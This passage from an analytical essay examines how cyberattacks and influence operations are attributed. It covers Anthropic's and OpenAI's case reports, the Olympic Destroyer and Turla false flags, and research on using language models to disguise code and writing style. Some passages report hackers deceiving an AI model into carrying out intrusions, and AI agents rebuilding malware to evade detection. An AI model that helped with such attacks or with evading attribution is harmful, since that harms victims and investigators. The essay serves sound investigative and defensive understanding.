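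The first answer would be the most valuable because it would come from records Anthropic had not supplied. Ideally, the reviewers would choose the cases themselves, since a company would be tempted to offer its strongest ones. They would also need some independence, because a firm that hopes to sell services to Anthropic has a reason to agree with it, and an American agency may have its own reasons to blame China.

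An easier option would be for the partners that already have the indicators to say publicly what they found. Even "we saw these servers in an earlier Chinese campaign" would provide a second source without anyone having to publish the servers' addresses.

### When the company has a stake in the answer

The case gave Anthropic a policy argument as well as publicity. In his testimony, Graham used it to argue for restrictions on selling advanced computer chips to China. He said these restrictions had kept Chinese developers behind, so the hackers had to use an American model, which allowed Anthropic to catch them. Two Democratic members of Congress used the hearing to criticize President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, and Magaziner cited the attack. The argument depends on the attribution to China, since an attack by criminals in another country would not have been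 a reason to keep chips from China.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that regulators would drive open-source models out of existence. His accusation mainly concerns Anthropic's claim about the AI's autonomy, because a story about dangerous AI could support regulation regardless of who the hackers were. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released open models.

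None of this shows that Anthropic was wrong. The case also embarrassed the company, which had to admit that hackers had fooled its model and broken into real organisations. But a company that uses an attribution to argue for a policy has a particular duty to show its evidence.

OpenAI had an even more direct interest in the two influence operations it exposed in June 2026. One blamed AI data centres, which OpenAI needs, for higher electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected this second operation to X accounts whose supposed owners complained that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data, which OpenAI said was entirely false.

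OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts and no sign that the data-centre campaign had spread beyond its own accounts. It called the debate over AI policy legitimate and acknowledged that the operators had exploited existing public concerns about energy prices. It argued that the operations mattered because they showed Chinese operators testing messages against AI infrastructure, which it described as a foundation of American technological leadership and economic growth. That description is an argument for building data centres and is not evidence of who was behind the posts.

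People who oppose data centres could reasonably object that the report makes their cause look Chinese. The operators posted links to real news stories about electricity prices, and being shared by a covert campaign did not make those stories less accurate. Almost nobody noticed the campaign, and OpenAI might have given it much less attention if it had targeted another industry, such as dairy. The company's interests may therefore have influenced its choice of cases and its framing more than its attribution, which was cautious enough to leave the second group's employer unidentified.

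The evidence about the complaints over ChatGPT data also needs more care because OpenAI was both the investigator and the target. None of the accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had to rely on their behaviour on X. These accounts repeatedly amplified accounts from the tariff campaign, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting it looked fake, and most or all had few followers. X appears to have suspended them independently of OpenAI's assessment.

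This is decent evidence of coordination, and outsiders could have checked much of it while the posts were still public. But a fake account's complaint doesn't show whether a data breach occurred, and readers largely have to take OpenAI's word that none did. OpenAI compared the campaign with earlier Chinese operations against the reputations of Lynas and other rare-earths companies. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant had investigated those operations, and OpenAI could have asked a similar outside group to examine the accounts attacking its reputation.

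## False flags, imitation and other causes of misattribution

An attribution can be wrong because attackers planted evidence to make someone else look responsible, which investigators call a false flag, or because investigators misread evidence that nobody planted. The clearest examples of misleading evidence come from conventional hacking, before attackers had language models.

### Olympic Destroyer

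In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers during the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* recounts that within days, research teams had found features they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea.

Securelist found that the malware's eraser deleted files in almost the same way as a program from Lazarus, a hacking group that researchers link to North Korea. By itself, this was weak evidence of a link to North Korea, but a second match looked much stronger. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, the "Rich header", in most programs they build. It lists the tools and how many components each one produced. The eraser had exactly the same Rich header as the Lazarus program, which suggested that the same people had built both.

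Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the rest of the file. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a version of Microsoft's programming software from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and it contained startup code that only the 2010 version produces. The researchers concluded that someone had copied the header from the Lazarus program. They also found another copy of the eraser, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on the Games' hotels, with a genuine header. The attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to forge it.

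This showed that someone had tried to frame Lazarus, but not who. On 15 October 2020 a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six Russians, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* (2020) identifies them as officers in Unit 74455 of the GRU. The charges included conspiracy, computer hacking and wire fraud, and covered several other attacks, including two that caused blackouts in Ukraine. The Department of Justice pointed out that Russian athletes could not compete under their own flag because of a state-backed doping programme, which gave Russia a motive that North Korea lacked. An indictment is only an accusation, but this one named individuals, whom nobody could have identified from the malware alone.

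### Turla's takeover of Iranian hackers

In October 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla, the Russian group that CrowdStrike calls Venomous Bear, had taken over parts of an Iranian hacking operation. According to NSA (2019), Turla broke into the Iranians' computers and copied lists of their victims, login details, and the code needed to build their tools. It used the Iranians' control panels to send its own malware to victims. It also scanned more than 3,500 network addresses for backdoors the Iranians had left behind.

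An investigator at one of these victims could have found real Iranian malware that had first received commands from an Iranian group's server. Checking for forgery, as Kaspersky did, would not have helped, because nothing in the malware was fake. The agencies worked out what had happened by comparing many victims. Some had Turla's own malware as well as the Iranian tools, and some of the Iranian tools had received connections from both groups' servers.

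Computer Weekly reported that the attacks appeared to be Iranian when they were not. But this may not have been a false flag in the strict sense, because misleading investigators may have been only a welcome side effect. The NSA described Turla's aim as getting intelligence from more victims, and did not say that Turla wanted Iran to take the blame. The Iranians almost certainly didn't know what Turla was doing.

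### The cost of faking a clue

The easier a clue is to fake, the weaker it generally is as evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hacking group leaves a certain trace in 80% of its attacks, and that the same trace appears by coincidence in 0.1% of other attacks. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.001 = 800, so the trace is excellent evidence. Now suppose that attackers also copy the trace to frame the group in 5% of other attacks. The trace then appears in about 5.1% of other attacks, and the ratio falls to about 16. Even if the group always left the trace and coincidences never happened, the ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

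The table gives a rough ranking of some clues, based on judgement. A well-funded agency would find some of them much easier to fake than a lone criminal would.

| Clue | Difficulty of faking it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user's statement about their employer | Very easy | Typing it costs nothing |
| Use of malware that anyone can download | Very easy | Many groups already use it |
| Build records inside a program | Fairly easy for an expert | They also have to match the rest of the program |
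| A year of another country's office hours | Hard | Staff would have to follow that timetable every day |
| Use of a group's private servers and keys | Very hard | Someone has to break into the group, as Turla did |
| Searches of a police database | Very hard | The user needs real access |

Much of what AI companies publish about accounts, such as the language of prompts or the role a user claims to have, is relatively easy to fake, though keeping up the deception over hundreds of sessions is harder.

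Clues also become riskier to rely on once it is widely known that investigators look for them. The makers of Olympic Destroyer forged its Rich header in the hope that a researcher would examine it. AI companies have mentioned lunch breaks and Simplified Chinese characters in several reports, so a careful operator could fake those clues for the same reason.

Investigators can also be too quick to suspect a false flag. Almost any evidence could be forged, so someone determined to blame a particular country can use that possibility to dismiss every clue that points elsewhere. Investigators should give a clue less weight the easier and more useful it would be to forge, but they should dismiss it entirely only if they have positive evidence of forgery, such as the mismatch between the Rich header and the program.

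### Honest mistakes

Attackers share code for the same reasons other programmers do. Cisco Talos, the security research team of the technology company Cisco, noted that two unconnected groups may appear related because they use code from the same source. Besides the forgery, Olympic Destroyer had two components that shared a good deal of code with other malware families, but only because their makers had all used Mimikatz, an open-source tool.

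Anchoring and confirmation bias cause other mistakes. Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer one hears, and confirmation bias is looking for evidence that supports a belief and explaining away evidence against it. An investigator who has heard that an account belongs to a Chinese group may see a quiet hour at noon as a lunch break, then decide that work on a Chinese holiday must have been urgent. The same investigator might have treated the holiday work as important evidence if they had first heard that the account belonged to a Malaysian criminal gang.

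Kaspersky's two accounts of its own investigation suggest how easily this can happen. In one, Kaspersky said the Rich header and other similarities had led its researchers to preliminarily conclude that Lazarus was responsible, but they looked again because the motive and some of the methods didn't fit. In the other, Securelist said the match had felt like a false flag from the beginning. Different researchers may have had different first impressions, or hindsight may have made the early doubts seem stronger. In either case, the researchers avoided a mistake because they took the contrary evidence seriously and held back from naming anyone.

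One defence, as with overconfidence, is to consider every plausible culprit. The similar file-deletion code was quite likely whether Lazarus was responsible or someone was imitating it, so it did little to help investigators choose between the two. Another defence is to have a colleague assess the evidence before hearing whom the first investigator suspects.

### Corrections and disputes

In late 2017 and early 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published two advisories about Turla's use of tools called Neuron and Nautilus. NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) updated those advisories after the NCSC and its American partners studied more victims and concluded that the tools were very likely Iranian.

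The agencies did not withdraw their finding that Turla had used the tools. But a reader of the original advisories who treated Neuron as a sign of Turla could have counted some of the Iranians' victims as Turla's. An AI company that matched an account to the tools in 2018 could easily have attributed it to the wrong country.

The best-known dispute about AI accounts, over GTG-1002, is not a correction, because nobody has shown that someone other than China was responsible.

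Public corrections are a poor measure of the error rate, because outsiders can rarely check whether an attribution is right. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI company has published 40 attributions and four are wrong. If each mistake has a 5% chance of being publicly corrected, there is an 81% chance (0.95⁴) that none of them will be, so a company with a 10% error rate would probably appear to have made no mistakes.

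### The decline of sophistication as a clue

Investigators used to treat a large, technically advanced operation as evidence that a state was behind it, because few others had enough skilled people. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, and gave GTG-50014, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, as an example.

The French-speaking operator frkoo downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Another attack went from one stolen developer token to full control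 of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

The affiliates' victims also included an airline, where they reached systems with tens of millions of passenger records, and a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data. An investigator who saw only the airline intrusion might reasonably have suspected an intelligence agency, since passenger records show who travels where and with whom.

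Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of state operations but only 5% of criminal ones used to reach this scale. Scale then had a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of a state. If AI lets 40% of criminal operations reach it, the ratio falls to 1.5. An investigator who starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a state is responsible would raise the probability to 75% with the old ratio, but only to 27% with the new one.

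How attackers use their access is now a better guide to whether they are linked to a state. The affiliates demanded ransoms, and frkoo ran a shop for stolen payment cards. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies it was extorting. A spy agency would normally have little interest in these activities, though it could imitate an extortion gang as cover.

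Carelessness is also evidence, though less obvious. Although frkoo could search 1.8 million apps, they exposed the address of one of their own servers and several of the secret tokens that controlled their Telegram bots. This mixture of skill and carelessness fits an individual with a good model better than a professional team, although professionals make mistakes too. It may become common, since a model can write advanced tools for people who don't know how to hide their tracks.

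### Disguising a programmer's style

Authorship analysis tries to identify people by habits such as how they name variables or where they put commas. If a model writes or rewrites the work, some of those habits disappear. Experiments suggest that the loss varies widely with how much the model changes.

In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) trained seven language models to recognise programmers from their code, then tested them on disguised code. They had GPT-4 alter solutions to programming puzzles by 198 programmers, making one specific kind of change at a time. Only 42% of the roughly 114,000 altered programs still worked, and 35,498 passed all the researchers' checks. These fooled the recognition models between 16% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. The model with the 57% rate had been only partly trained for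 the task, and the next highest rate was 29%.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (Pordanesh and Tan, 2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller test. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite ten pieces of Java code in 16 ways each. A classifier that was normally 95% accurate failed to recognise 24% of GPT-3.5's versions and 29% of GPT-4's. But of the 80 rewrites the researchers tested, only eight both worked and escaped recognition. The classifier identified the project the code came from, not the programmer, so the result applies only indirectly to identifying people.

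These figures probably understate what current models can do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and today's models break working code much less often. Dipongkor and colleagues also limited each rewrite to one type of change. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) tested more thorough rewriting on 250 programs with deliberately hidden marks. When stronger models restructured the programs, almost none of the marks survived. A model that chooses every name and structure afresh is likely to remove much of the evidence of a programmer's habits too, although habits are not the same as hidden marks.

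Attackers often change their code. The Russian group GTG-20006 used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Each new version was meant to avoid detection, but it may also have less in common with the samples investigators have on file.

An AI model may leave its own style in the code it writes. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify, nearly 90% of the time, which of 20 models had written a piece of code. Such a classifier might help an AI company decide whether its model wrote some malware, but it can't identify the user. If thousands of attackers use the same model, their code may become more alike, and investigators could mistake unrelated groups for one.

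AI also helps investigators identify who wrote a piece of code. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025), language models picked the right programmer from more than 500 candidates about 65% of the time, given only one known sample from each. An investigator who relied on this method would still name an innocent programmer in about a third of cases, even if the real author were among the candidates.

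### Hiding a writer and imitating one

Current models can hide a writer's style well. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, then tried to match each rewrite to its original by style alone. The matches were right 14.3% of the time for GPT-5.4 and only 1.7% and 1.0% for the other two models, compared with 0.3% for guessing. All three models pushed the stories towards the same polished style, with fewer contractions and less use of "I". Asking them to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by about a third.

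The content changed little, so an investigator who had both versions could easily match them. But an investigator who had only a propagandist's old blog and new AI-polished articles on other subjects would probably learn very little from the style.

Imitating a particular person is harder. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) gave GPT-4o samples of people's writing and asked it to rewrite other text in their style. They used emails by 76 people, text messages by 46 and tweets by 60, and tested the results with six methods that forensic linguists and computer scientists use. The methods mostly rejected the imitations, however elaborate the prompt. Some rejected them more reliably than they rejected genuine writing by other people, perhaps because the model used a wider vocabulary than one person normally does.

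This is somewhat reassuring about false flags, because a model that can hide an operator's style may still fail to frame a specific victim. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers only prompted it. A model trained specifically for imitation might do better.

In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite one AI model's text so that it looked like another's. They started with summaries by Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT, which classifiers could tell apart with 86% accuracy. After the small model rewrote the summaries, the classifiers attributed them to the model being imitated 61% of the time on average, compared with 33% for the best existing method.

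Yuan and colleagues had to fool classifiers that chose among only four models, which is much easier than passing for one person among millions. Their result matters most for disputes like the one over Moonshot, where users might try to show from style alone that Kimi's answers came from Claude. Such evidence would be much easier to challenge than a word-for-word match with Anthropic's records.

### Automated attribution

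Security firms could also use software to identify the attacker, but software trained on a list of known groups may not recognise when malware comes from a group outside that list. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, tested this with malware from 12 hacking groups. Their best conventional classifier had a precision of 91%, which roughly means that 91% of the names it gave were right. When they removed one group at a time from its training data but kept that group's malware in the test, the average precision fell to 78%.

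The worst result came from removing the Gorgon Group, which researchers suspect is based in Pakistan, from the training data. Precision fell to 54%, and the classifier labelled many of the group's 193 samples as APT28 or APT29, two groups that researchers associate with Russia. The classifier could only assign the names of groups in its training data, so any label it gave these samples was wrong.

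To address this, the researchers allowed the software to leave samples unattributed. A cautious version did so for an average of 88% of samples from the missing group, and its precision was 96%, but it also failed to attribute about a fifth of the malware from known groups. It still did badly with the Gorgon Group, leaving only 53% of its samples unattributed.

Even a low error rate produces many wrong names when most samples come from groups that are new to the software. In the hardest test by Williams and colleagues, 87% of the samples came from 60 such groups, and the software named no group for 94% of those samples. In 1,000 samples from this test, it would wrongly name a group for about 52 of the 870 from new groups. It would also name a group for about 91 of the other 130. At most 91 of those 143 names, or 64%, would be right, which is hard to reconcile with the 92% precision that the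 researchers report for this test.

Language models can also suggest a culprit from a description of an attack. *AURA* (2025) found that GPT-4o named the right group 63% of the time from more than 150 possibilities, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right country 83% of the time. These are old models, and the percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 30 cases. Countries are easier to identify partly because there are fewer of them. The models' training data may also have included reports on some of the attacks, in which case the models were repeating someone else's attribution.

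Newer models do better on some tests, but the scores depend heavily on the test. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight sets of cybersecurity questions. On two similar tests in which models name the attacker, GPT-5.4 scored 74% and 33%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86% and 47%. Such differences came mainly from whether a test gave partial credit and how it treated aliases. For example, a model that answers "Cozy Bear" when the answer sheet says "APT29", another name for the same group, may be marked right on one test and wrong on another.

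All these tests also treat existing attributions as correct. If analysts wrongly blamed a group for an attack in 2018, a system that names the same group is scored as correct. Automated attribution may be useful for suggesting groups that an investigator would not have considered, but its agreement with published reports is a form of circular reporting unless it uses new evidence.

### New records

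AI weakens some old clues but creates new ones. An operator who asks a hosted model to rewrite malware may hide their style from the victim, but the model's provider has both the original and the new version and can link them even if no classifier could.

Agents can leave especially useful records because they need stored notes to continue their work. In GTG-10007, the operation in Changsha, agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions to resume an attack in a later session. A conventional hacker might keep such notes on a private computer that investigators would never see.

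These records help only when the operator uses a hosted model and the provider keeps the data. An operator who runs an open model on their own computer gets much of the same help without sending any prompts to an AI company. Careful operators have the most reason to do this, so the cases that AI companies solve may make operators look more careless than they are. If the operator used stolen API keys, the records may at first point to the keys' owner.

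### The harm of a wrong name

A person wrongly linked to a hacking group can suffer much more than the loss of an account. If a company mistakenly tied a Persian-speaking user to the opposition group MEK and published enough detail to identify them, the user or their relatives in Iran could face arrest. A student who appeared in a report as a suspected Chinese spy might have trouble getting a visa or a job long after the company had restored the account.

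Misattribution can harm companies. A business might lose access to a model it depends on because a hacker used its stolen key, and a company wrongly accused of copying a model might face sanctions. Williams and colleagues warn that analysts lose trust in software that produces misleading names. Readers could likewise lose trust in AI companies' reports if several well-publicised attributions turned out to be wrong.

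Some attackers may want to undermine confidence in security researchers as well as to incriminate the innocent, and The Japan Times (2018) described false flags as a way to do both. It quoted Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky, who said after Olympic Destroyer that attribution was "getting impossible". The American indictment two and a half years later suggests he was too pessimistic, at least about cases that governments investigate with all their powers.

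Misattribution can do the most damage between governments. North and South Korean athletes marched together at the opening ceremony in Pyeongchang on the day of the attack. If South Korea had publicly blamed the North, it could have spoiled a rare improvement in their relations while the real attackers escaped attention. In the Turla case, a Middle Eastern government that found Iranian malware on its computers could have retaliated against Iran, whose hackers were also among Turla's victims.
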